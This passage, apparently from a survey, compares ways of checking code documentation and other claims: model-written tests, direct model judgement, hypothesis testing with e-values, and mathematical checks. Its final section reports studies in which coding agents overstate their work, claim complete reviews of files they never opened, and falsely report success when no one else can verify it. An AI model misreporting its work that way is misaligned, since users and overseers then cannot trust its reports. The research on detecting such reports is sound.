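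Chen, Zhu and colleagues could separate the two explanations better, because each of their four models wrote test inputs that the researchers could run on every model's repairs. Here, the models chose repairs from prepared pieces of code. The expected results came from running the program as it was before the update, so a model's mistakes could affect only the choice of inputs. The table shows the share of wrong repairs that passed, on the 21 tasks where all four models wrote usable inputs.

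| Test inputs by | Repairs by GPT-5.6-luna | Repairs by Qwen3-8B | Repairs by gpt-oss-20b | Repairs by qwen3.6-35b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0% | 16% | 13% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40% | 14% | 18% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20% | 26% | 27% | 2% |
| qwen3.6-35b | 40% | 16% | 21% | 23% |

On average, 16% of wrong repairs passed when the same model had written the test inputs, and 19% when a different model had. Chen, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the test writer's ability may matter more than its independence, though they planned this analysis only after seeing the results. But for gpt-oss-20b and qwen3.6-35b, their own inputs let through more wrong repairs than any other model's, while for the other two models, their own inputs let through the fewest. The sample of 30 to 70 wrong repairs per model is too small to settle the question, but the results suggest that it is a mistake to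 replace a strong test writer with a weaker one just for independence.

Hiding the code stops a model from copying the code's results into its tests, and Konstantinou and colleagues found that models detected more faults when the code was hidden. But a model can still misunderstand the task. The tests in *BOBA* came from the specification alone, and most of Fable 5's wrong programs still passed the tests it wrote.

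An example from a person can add information that the model lacks. The company could state that leave from 2 to 4 March is three days, and the function would fail that test. Chen, Zhu and colleagues measured the value of such examples by checking every wrong repair that their prepared pieces of code allowed. With ordinary inputs, 41% of these repairs passed. Adding one input that the researchers wrote from the notes on the update reduced this to 6.5%. Three inputs from GPT-5.6-luna, which was given the notes but not the program, reduced it to 7.0%. A capable model can therefore choose good inputs if a trusted source supplies the expected results.

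When the models wrote whole programs, the human example caught eight of the nine wrong programs by gpt-oss-20b that had passed the model's own tests, but only four of the 15 by GPT-5.6-luna, the strongest model. The researchers knew from the notes which behaviour had changed, but someone checking a comment usually doesn't know which statement is doubtful, so a single example may miss the mistake.

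Even a person and a model can overlook the same faults. Chen, Zhu and colleagues added 297 wrong programs that were hard to catch because they gave the old results on ordinary inputs. The human-written example missed 31 of them and GPT-5.6-luna's inputs missed 24. If these misses had been independent, both would have missed the same two or three programs, but they shared ten. Most of those ten had a slightly wrong limit or applied a rule too broadly, and exposing them would take inputs close to the point where the behaviour should change.

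## Whether running tests works better than asking a model to judge

A simpler proposal is to show a model the comment and the code and ask whether they agree. This can take a single request and doesn't require compiling the project. The model can also check statements that no test covers. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) describes a trial of an automatic documentation audit with 20 planted errors, only two of which concerned what a script does. The others included wrong file paths, schedules and item counts, which a model can check by reading the project's files.

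Running tests worked better than asking a model directly in experiments by Kang and colleagues and by Kiecker and colleagues. The models used as judges, GPT-3.5 and the small GPT-4.1 mini, also wrote the tests, so neither method had the advantage of a better model. The results don't show which method would improve more with a stronger model.

### Judging recorded behaviour

Lee, An and Yoo (2025), in *METAMON*, combine tests with judgement by turning document testing around. Their tests come from the code, and a model compares the results with the documentation:

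1. EvoSuite runs the method and writes tests that record what it returns.
2. A model receives one test, the method's name and inputs, and its documentation, but not its body. It answers whether the recorded result is correct, incorrect or undecidable according to the documentation.
3. The model answers the same question about an altered test that demands the opposite, for example "does not equal" instead of "equals". A consistent model should reverse its answer.
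4. The model answers each version five times, and the program averages the answers into a score from −1 (the behaviour contradicts the documentation) to 1 (it agrees).

In one example, a faulty method in commons-lang should have extracted the package name "line" from "line.separator" but returned "ine". EvoSuite recorded "ine" as the expected result, so the test passed, and the model had to notice that the documentation called for a different result. All the evidence about whether the code matches its documentation therefore comes from the model's judgment of the recorded results.

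Lee and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 on 9,482 tests from five Defects4J projects. In half of the tests, a planted fault had changed the recorded result. When every negative score counted as a mismatch, precision was 0.72 and recall was 0.48. With a stricter cutoff of −0.4, precision rose to 0.93 and recall fell to 0.20, close to CASCADE's 0.88 and 0.21 on an even mix. Lee's recall figures are inflated, however, because the dataset included a fault only if EvoSuite had written a test that recorded its effect. The method also skips tests that expect an error, so it cannot check a comment's statements about errors.

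The altered question was essential. With only the original question, tests with negative scores were no more likely than chance to contain a wrong result. The researchers also examined 21 wrong results that the model had confidently accepted, and attributed 16 to poor reasoning. In one case, some of GPT-3.5's answers treated one half as smaller than one third. Using GPT-4 on such cases lowered the average score from at least 0.8 to −0.16, so a better model reduces this weakness.

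### Rewriting the code from its description

Eghbali, Liu and Pradel (2026), in *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence*, use a model's judgement to improve documentation as well as check it. Like CASCADE, their tool Documentary has a model write the function again from its documentation. It then compares the two versions by reading them instead of running tests:

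1. A model reads the docstring and the rest of the file and writes a new function body.
2. The same model lists the differences between the new body and the original and decides whether the two are equivalent. Its instructions are to ignore errors that the code does not raise explicitly.
3. If the bodies differ, the model revises the docstring to remove the differences and returns to the first step, for up to five rounds.
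4. If they still differ, the model deletes whatever in the docstring does not match the original code, and compares once more.

The researchers ran Documentary with GPT-4.1 nano, a very small model, on 238 functions from 12 Python projects. The model then rewrote each function from the final docstring, and the researchers ran the projects' own tests on the new code. The new code gave the same test results as the original for 127 functions (53%), compared with 81 (34%) when the model wrote the docstring in one step.

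The tests confirmed only 66% of the docstrings the model had declared equivalent. A later part of the paper gives 88.9% and does not explain the difference. The model may have judged some of the others correctly, because the tests ran on a fresh rewrite rather than the version it had approved.

A docstring can also pass this check and still contain a false statement. One docstring that the paper lists as equivalent describes a web component that reads a list of permitted sites from a setting. According to the docstring, if the setting is missing, the list is empty, "allowing all origins". An empty list does not allow every site, because this web framework requires an asterisk for that. But the docstring is right that the list is empty, which is all a model needs to rebuild the code. Documentary therefore checks whether a description is enough to reproduce the function, not whether every sentence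 in it is true.

### Direct judgement by newer models

No published experiment appears to have compared tests generated from comments with a current model's direct judgement of the same comments. It is therefore unclear whether tests still work better, but several studies measure how well newer models judge.

Asking a model directly whether code matches its documentation produces far too many reports. In *DocPrism*, Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2025) used standard prompts to ask GPT-4.1 about 1,991 documented functions from 20 popular projects, and it flagged between 82% and 91% of them, depending on the programming language. Many of the reports concerned details that the documentation had left out. The researchers' tool asks the model separately whether the documentation promises something the code lacks, whether the two conflict, and whether the code does something undocumented, then discards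 the answers to the last question. With the open model Llama 3.1 70B, this method reduced the flagged share from over 90% to 17%. The researchers checked the 337 flagged functions and accepted 211 (63%).

DocPrism produced a true report for 11% of all functions, while CASCADE produced one for 0.4% of the functions it checked in real projects. The projects and standards differ, and about a fifth of DocPrism's correct findings concerned things like names, types and parameter lists, which tests often cannot check. Still, the gap suggests either that tests miss a great deal or that the readers of DocPrism's reports judged them generously.

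The reports may have been judged generously. One accepted report concerns a function in the data library pandas that switches on a test mode. According to its documentation, each successful use of a certain calculation engine will then be recorded. DocPrism flagged the documentation because the function itself stores no such record. Other functions in the same file store it once the mode is on, so the documentation is arguably accurate. A test that switched the mode on and ran a suitable calculation could have settled the question.

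Ulfat, Sabit and Hossain (2026), in *Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts*, tested stronger judges. They took 456 Java methods and planted errors in the documentation, the code or both. They then had seven models look for conflicts without telling them which versions had been altered. The table compares some of their results with those of the two methods that run code. The last column is calculated for a case where one pair in ten is mismatched.

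| Method | Model | Source of the mismatches | Mismatches flagged | Accurate pairs flagged | Precision, 10% mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASCADE | GPT-4.1 mini | Errors that developers later corrected | 21% | 4% | 0.39 |
| METAMON | GPT-3.5 | Planted in the code | 48% | 18% | 0.22 |
| Direct judgement | GPT-4o | Planted in either or both | 50% | 6% | 0.48 |
| Direct judgement | Claude Opus 4.6 | Planted in either or both | 78% | 15% | 0.37 |
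| Direct judgement | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Planted in either or both | 91% | 39% | 0.21 |
| Direct judgement | GPT-5.2 | Planted in the documentation | 88% | 11% | 0.47 |

(METAMON's figures count single tests, not methods.)

On these figures, GPT-5.2 matches CASCADE's precision and finds four times as many mismatches. But planted errors are probably easier to notice. When Kiecker and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 mini the whole class and asked about real errors by developers, it flagged 46% of the mismatched pairs and 36% of the accurate ones. GPT-4o, an older but larger model, did much better on the planted errors, so some of the improvement in the table probably comes from the dataset. The unaltered documentation may also contain real errors, and flagging one would count here as a false alarm.

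The results depended on where the error was. When only the code had changed, the models detected 21 to 43 percentage points fewer conflicts than when both the code and the documentation had changed. Documentation usually goes out of date this way, when a developer edits the code and forgets to update the comment. A model's new mistake about existing code is closer to the easier case, where the error is in the documentation. Subtle conflicts were also harder to detect, with GPT-5.2 finding 68% of them compared with 90% of the blatant ones.

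### What running the code adds

*Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) compares judging code with and without running it, using programming-contest problems instead of comments. Its method writes inputs from the problem description, runs the program on them, and asks a model whether each result fits the description. As in METAMON, the model does not see the code when it judges. The method raised the Matthews correlation coefficient (a measure of accuracy on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) by up to 39% over having the model read the description and the code.

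In one example, the description of a game implied that Alice should win, but the program named Bob. A model that read the code followed its logic and accepted Bob as the winner, but the same model noticed the contradiction when given only the input and the result. Reading the code seems to mislead models when they judge programs, much as it does when they write tests. However, the researchers deliberately avoided the strongest models in this study and used three open ones small enough for a single graphics card.

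Results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 also suggest that running tests works better. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked models whether short programs met their requirements and had them write a fix for any program they rejected. Claude rejected 46% of the correct HumanEval programs. The researchers then ran the original program and the fix on the same tests, and overturned the rejection if the results supported the original. This lowered the share of correct programs rejected to 9%, while the share of faulty programs accepted rose only from 1.9% to 3.1%. But the tests included the benchmark's own, which are far more trustworthy than tests a model has just written, and someone checking a comment usually has no comparable tests.

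Careful reading of code can sometimes replace running tests. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 predicted whether two proposed fixes for the same bug would give the same test results. The model could search the project's files but not run its code. On 170 difficult pairs, it was right 78% of the time when it reasoned freely and 89% when it had to trace each test through the code. Tracing took nearly three times as many steps. On 200 more typical pairs, the model was right 93% of the time with tracing.

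One difficult pair of fixes came from the web framework Django. One fix crashed, though both seemed to print the last two digits of a year. It called `format`, but the file defined its own function of that name, which cannot handle a plain number. The model found the error only by tracing the call, whereas running the fix once would have exposed it.

The closest thing to a direct comparison of the two methods in current models comes from coding tasks. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) interrupted seven models as they were about to finish and told them either to inspect their changes or to run the program and check it. Inspecting raised the average success rate by 0.7 percentage points on one benchmark and 0.5 on another. Running the program raised it by 2.6 points on the first and lowered it by 0.5 on the second, so neither instruction was clearly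 better. Having a separate model review the work added between 3.9 and 9.5 points. These reviewers could all run code, so the gain may come as much from having a separate reviewer as from running code.

A model reading code can also find faults that automatic checks miss. In *More with Less* (2026), a model reviewed 999 translations of scientific programs and rejected 117 that had passed the checks run during translation. The most common reasons were placeholder code, numerical errors and skipped verification. The model's verdict is the only evidence that the 117 were bad.

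### Wording, explanations and cost

Small changes to a question can greatly change a judge's answers. GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct HumanEval programs when Jin and Chen asked for a plain yes or no, 59% when they also asked for an explanation, and 73% when they asked for a fix as well. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 26% to 36%. By contrast, in *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (2025), which compares descriptions of code changes with the changes themselves, step-by-step reasoning made models raise fewer false alarms and miss more real mismatches.

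The result also depends on how a program reads the model's answer. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 15% of the unaltered pairs when Ulfat and colleagues counted only conflicts in its final report, but 79% when they counted a mention anywhere in its answer. Users can't rely on the model's stated confidence either, because for six of the seven models it barely differed between conflicts found and conflicts missed. The wording of a prompt also affects which tests a model writes, but anyone can rerun a finished test and will normally get the same result.

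A judge's explanation is harder to check than a failing test. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly rejected a faulty program, its explanation nearly always described the symptom correctly but named the right type of mistake in only 58% to 75% of cases, depending on the benchmark. DocPrism highlights the conflicting passages, yet Xu and colleagues still needed 5 to 15 minutes to check each flagged function, and the longer checks were usually spent reading other functions that it called. About 35% of DocPrism's false reports arose because the model lacked information about what a called function did. A test avoids this problem because it runs the called functions too.

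The computing itself is cheap. Documentary took 34 seconds and about one cent per function, and DocPrism took 22 seconds on one data-centre processor. People's time costs much more. Suppose 100 of 10,000 methods have false documentation, and each report takes 5 to 15 minutes to check:

| Method | False descriptions found | False alarms | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judgement, at GPT-5.2's rates | 88 | 1,089 | 98 to 294 |
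| CASCADE | 21 | about 380 | 33 to 100 |
| CASCADE, only on methods the judge flagged | 18 | 41 | 5 to 15 |

The last row assumes that the two methods make their mistakes independently. They probably don't, since wording that confuses a judge may also confuse a test writer, so more false alarms would survive in practice. The combination also finds fewer than a fifth of the errors, though a stronger test writer would probably recover more of the 88 errors the judge found.

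## Whether the method works for claims that are not about code

Functions are convenient to check because a computer can run them. A model can write tests for other claims too, if they meet three conditions:

1. There is something to run or query, such as a program, a database or a log.
2. The claim has an observable consequence, meaning a result that would probably be different if the claim were false.
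3. The standard is independent of the claim, so a mistake in one does not automatically appear in the other.

| Claim | What to run or query | Observable consequence | Independent standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This method ignores case" | The method | "HELLO world!" counts as starting with "hell" | Code by someone other than the comment's author |
| "Gene A regulates protein B" | Databases of measurements | A statistical relation between the two | Data that other people collected |
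| "The total cost is 8c + 6" | Algebra software | The answer satisfies the problem's conditions | The problem itself |
| "I read every file" | A log of the agent's actions | Text from every file appears in the log | A log that the agent cannot edit |
| "The bug is fixed" | The changed program | The case that used to fail now works | Tests that the agent has not seen |
| "The developers chose this method for its speed" | Nothing that would settle it | None, since the code runs the same whatever the reason | The developers' own account |

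Tests cannot establish that developers chose a method because it is fast. A test could show that the method is fast, but the developers may have chosen it out of habit. For the same reason, tests rarely detect the intent errors that Kang and colleagues found in comments. A model can search old messages and design documents for a stated reason, but it then relies on what somebody wrote, not on how the program behaves. Nobody can test a claim such as "this function is easy to read" until people agree on a measure of readability.

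### Hypotheses about data

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, present POPPER, a system that tests hypotheses against existing datasets. One of their examples is that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal. POPPER tries to refute the opposite statement, the null hypothesis that ZAP70 has no such role:

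1. A model sees the names of the available tables and columns, but not the data. It derives a consequence of the null hypothesis, for example that ZAP70's activity is unrelated to the activity of interleukin-2 genes.
2. A model rates how strongly this consequence follows from the null hypothesis, and POPPER discards the proposal if the rating is too low.
3. An agent writes and runs Python code to test the consequence and reports a p-value.
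4. POPPER converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the earlier ones. If the product is large enough, POPPER accepts the original hypothesis. Otherwise it designs another test, up to a fixed limit.

A small p-value counts against the null hypothesis and so supports the claim, whereas in document testing a contradicted consequence counts against the claim.

POPPER uses e-values because it runs several tests and decides after each one whether to continue. Someone who ran five independent tests and accepted a hypothesis whenever any p-value was below 0.1 would accept about 41% of false hypotheses (1 − 0.9^5). An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. In that case, the product of the tests' e-values behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one pound and can only place fair or unfavourable bets. On average the gambler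 cannot end up with more than one pound, so the chance of finishing with ten pounds or more is at most one in ten, whenever the gambler stops. POPPER therefore accepts at most 10% of false hypotheses if it accepts a hypothesis only when the product reaches 10. For a limit of α, the threshold is 1/α.

The conversion uses a constant κ between 0 and 1:

```
e = κ × p^(κ − 1)
```

If the null hypothesis is true, a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of this formula over that range is exactly 1. With κ = 0.5, which fits the figures in the ZAP70 example, the formula becomes e = 0.5/√p. The three completed tests then give:

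| What the test looked for | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical contact between ZAP70's protein and proteins of the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation with the activity of interleukin-2 genes across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| Association between rare variants of ZAP70 and related immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.06 | 61.5 |

The product passes 10 after the third test, so POPPER accepts the hypothesis. (The published product is 30.78, about half this one, apparently because POPPER counted a further test that produced no p-value as having a p-value of 1, which halves the product.) A p-value of 0.0088, which most researchers would call significant, gives an e-value of only 5.3. A single test would need a p-value of 0.0025 or less to reach 10. The standard has to be this strict so that testing can stop at any time.

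Huang, Jin and colleagues tested POPPER with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on DiscoveryBench, a collection of hypotheses from published research in six fields, and on two sets of hypotheses about genes. To create false hypotheses, they shuffled the columns of the data so that no real relation remained. The table gives the share of hypotheses each version accepted. The limit for false hypotheses was 10%.

| Version | Hypotheses | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
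|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | False | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| POPPER | True | 63.8% | 58.0% | 59.1% |
| Without the relevance rating | False | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| Without the relevance rating | True | 61.0% | 89.7% | 71.7% |
| Fisher's method of combining p-values | False | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |
| Fisher's method of combining p-values | True | 74.1% | 80.0% | 65.0% |

POPPER stayed close to or below the limit and accepted about six in ten true hypotheses. It was 9.7 times as fast as nine computational biologists and biostatisticians who tested some of the same hypotheses. Their error rates were similar to POPPER's, though the sample was small.

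The guarantee holds only if every consequence that POPPER tests follows from the null hypothesis, the choice of a test does not depend on the data it will use, and the decision to stop depends only on data already seen. POPPER's design meets the stopping condition. Hiding the data helps to keep the choice of tests independent, but a model trained on papers about these public databases may have already learned how some tests will turn out.

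The model has to judge whether a consequence follows from the null hypothesis, and it can be wrong. When three of the researchers rated 90 proposed tests, they considered 77% strongly implied, compared with 85% for the model. In the ZAP70 example, the correlation test could mislead because ZAP70 and interleukin-2 genes are active in some of the same immune cells, so their activity could be correlated even if neither affected the other. Shuffling the data also removes such correlations, so the error rates in the table don't include the mistakes they would cause, and POPPER may accept more than 10% of false hypotheses on real data. The error rate also depends heavily on the model. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER accepted 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses.

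A raw pass rate gives no such limit, because a pass rate of 80%, say, doesn't correspond to a known error rate. The odds formula from document testing comes closer. In the earlier example, where tests of inaccurate comments passed 60% of the time, the average factor for an inaccurate comment is 0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 1, so the factor is an e-value. Nine passes in a row would multiply to 13.3, enough to accept the comment with a 10% limit. But this requires knowing that tests of inaccurate comments pass at most 60% of the time, regardless of earlier results, and revising tests until they pass breaks that condition.

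Even with a valid limit, most of the hypotheses that POPPER accepts could be false if few of the hypotheses it tests are true. Similarly, CASCADE's precision falls when mismatches are rare.

### Mathematical answers

A mathematical answer can often be checked against the problem itself, which provides an independent standard. In *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked a version of GPT-4 that could run Python to verify its answers with code and revise its solution if the check failed. Accuracy on MATH, a collection of difficult school problems, rose from 69.7% to 73.5%. Checking answers in words produced no gain, with accuracy at 69.3%. About 96% of the answers that the code confirmed were right, so a right answer was roughly eight times as likely as a wrong one to be confirmed. The researchers also generated 16 solutions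 per problem and chose the answer by a vote that gave more weight to confirmed answers. This raised accuracy to 84.3%, though part of the gain probably came from voting alone.

A short example comes from Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AMTFV*. A chocolate bar costs c and a vanilla bar costs c + 2. Jamie buys one chocolate bar and three vanilla bars, Kevin buys five chocolate bars, and a model answers that they spend 8c + 6 in total. The check subtracts this answer from the cost of the bars, using the algebra library SymPy:

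```python
c = sympy.symbols("c")
sympy.simplify(c + 3*(c + 2) + 5*c - (8*c + 6))   # gives c
```

The difference should be zero, so the answer is wrong. The correct total is 9c + 6. The check would not have helped if the model had misread the problem and used the same wrong number of bars in both the answer and the code.

Two systems from 2026 use such checks to correct answers. In AMTFV, a model states what needs calculating, and a separate agent turns the request into code. *BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a step in which a model reviews the reasoning behind the answer. Both groups tested their systems on the same 170 competition problems and seven model configurations, and compared them with ProgCo-Py, an earlier method in which a model writes a Python check directly.

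| Method | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| ProgCo-Py | 12.2% | 4.2% |
| AMTFV | 18.4% | 2.8% |
| BiVerify | 40.3% | 4.1% |

BiVerify raised average accuracy from 45.6% to 65.7%. Checking only the answer raised it to 54.4%, and reviewing only the reasoning raised it to 61.4%, so much of BiVerify's gain came from a model's judgement of the reasoning, supported by calculations. These figures measure finding and repairing errors together, so the checks may have caught more wrong answers than the models corrected.

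An incomplete answer can pass a check that covers only part of the question. If a problem asks for all solutions of x² − 5x + 6 = 0 and a model answers x = 2, substituting 2 gives zero and the answer passes, even though x = 3 is also a solution. Like the all-lower-case test of `startsWithAny`, the check is correct but too weak, because it doesn't test whether any solutions are missing.

Stronger models made few errors for the methods to correct. DeepSeek-V4-Flash with step-by-step reasoning solved 88.8% of the 170 problems without help, including every problem in four of the five collections. AMTFV raised the number of correct answers by one, and BiVerify left the total unchanged. Several methods that relied on reflection or repeated attempts lowered the model's accuracy.

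*T1* (2025) describes a SymPy check that caught an error, 37 × 2 = 374, in a solution that a model had read and accepted. But the checking code can also be wrong. In another case, it rejected a correct answer because it compared the form of two equivalent expressions. It is usually safer to subtract one expression from the other and simplify the difference, as in the chocolate example. In *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), automatic checks on intermediate steps found a violation in only 22% to 72% of wrong answers, depending on the model.

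Mathematicians now use model-written checks in research. For *Eigenvalues of doubly stochastic matrices in large orders* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra wrote the verification software and its supporting data without help. The software uses exact fractions where it can. For quantities such as sines, it calculates an interval that contains the exact value, and it certifies a number as positive only if the whole interval is above zero, so rounding cannot produce a false confirmation. This does not protect against a program that checks the wrong formula. The mathematicians also checked the software and data themselves.

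### Coding agents' reports on their own work

When a coding agent finishes a task, it often reports something like "the bug is fixed and the tests pass". The second claim can be true while the first is false. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real sessions with the records of what the agents had done. They found that 37% of the reports contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. The results of their automatic detector imply that about a fifth of the individual claims were contradicted or unsupported.

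They also examined 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. In one session, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the work to the wrong place, so the user's pull request had not changed. In another, a plugin passed a start-up test with a stand-in for the real program, and the agent reported that it should start normally. The plugin hung as soon as the user tried it. Both agents had run tests that passed, but the tests did not cover what the agents reported.

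Checking a claim about an agent's actions requires a log, because tests of the finished code can't show which files the agent read. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review collections of files and checked the logs of 1,140 runs. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the log. By this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 68% of runs. In 53% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 28% it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

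An agent's bug fix is judged by hidden tests, which the agent cannot see or adjust. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared agents' own tests with the official tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from Python projects. Six models attempted every problem. When the models wrote test files, an average of 19.8% of the test runs ended in an error on problems they solved, compared with 21.3% on problems they did not solve. The difference was not statistically significant, so the error rate was almost no help in predicting whether the hidden tests would pass.

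That comparison may understate the value of the agents' tests, because it includes runs from before the repair was finished, when a good test ought to fail. Errors could also come from the computer's set-up. But the test files contained more statements that print values than checks that can fail. A printed value may help an agent understand the program, but a wrong value doesn't make the run fail.

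Writing more tests did not clearly help models solve more problems. GPT-5.2 wrote test files for 2.4% of the problems and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. These models differ in other ways, so Chen, Peng and colleagues also told four models to write more or fewer tests. The number of problems solved changed by at most 13 out of 500 for any model, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

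Agents also overestimate their chances of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), three models succeeded on 22% to 35% of tasks, and all three had predicted higher rates. In one example, an agent put the chance of success at 72% before anyone had written code, and a second agent raised it to 78% partway through. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), which covers business tasks, gives a possible reason. A wrong field name causes an immediate error, but a poor business decision does not. The agent almost always reported success, and the researchers found the mistakes only by checking the outcome separately.

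Hidden tests are an imperfect standard. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) cites earlier work in which agents could pass the official tests without solving the problem on 5.3% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Hidden tests also usually can't confirm an agent's explanation of a fault. In one session that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent blamed silent audio on one component. Bypassing a larger part of the audio code later worked, but the fault could have been anywhere in that part. To test the explanation, someone would have to change only the blamed component and compare the results.

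Agents' admissions of failure appear to be more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports with the records. All nine unsupported reports claimed that the work was complete, while the records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure.

False claims of success were also much rarer where someone else could check the result. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) covers 1,730 failed runs in simulated customer service. In airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records, it falsely claimed success in 45% and 48% of failures. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the outcome independently, it did so in 3%. The tasks differed in other ways, so the customer's access may not explain the whole gap.
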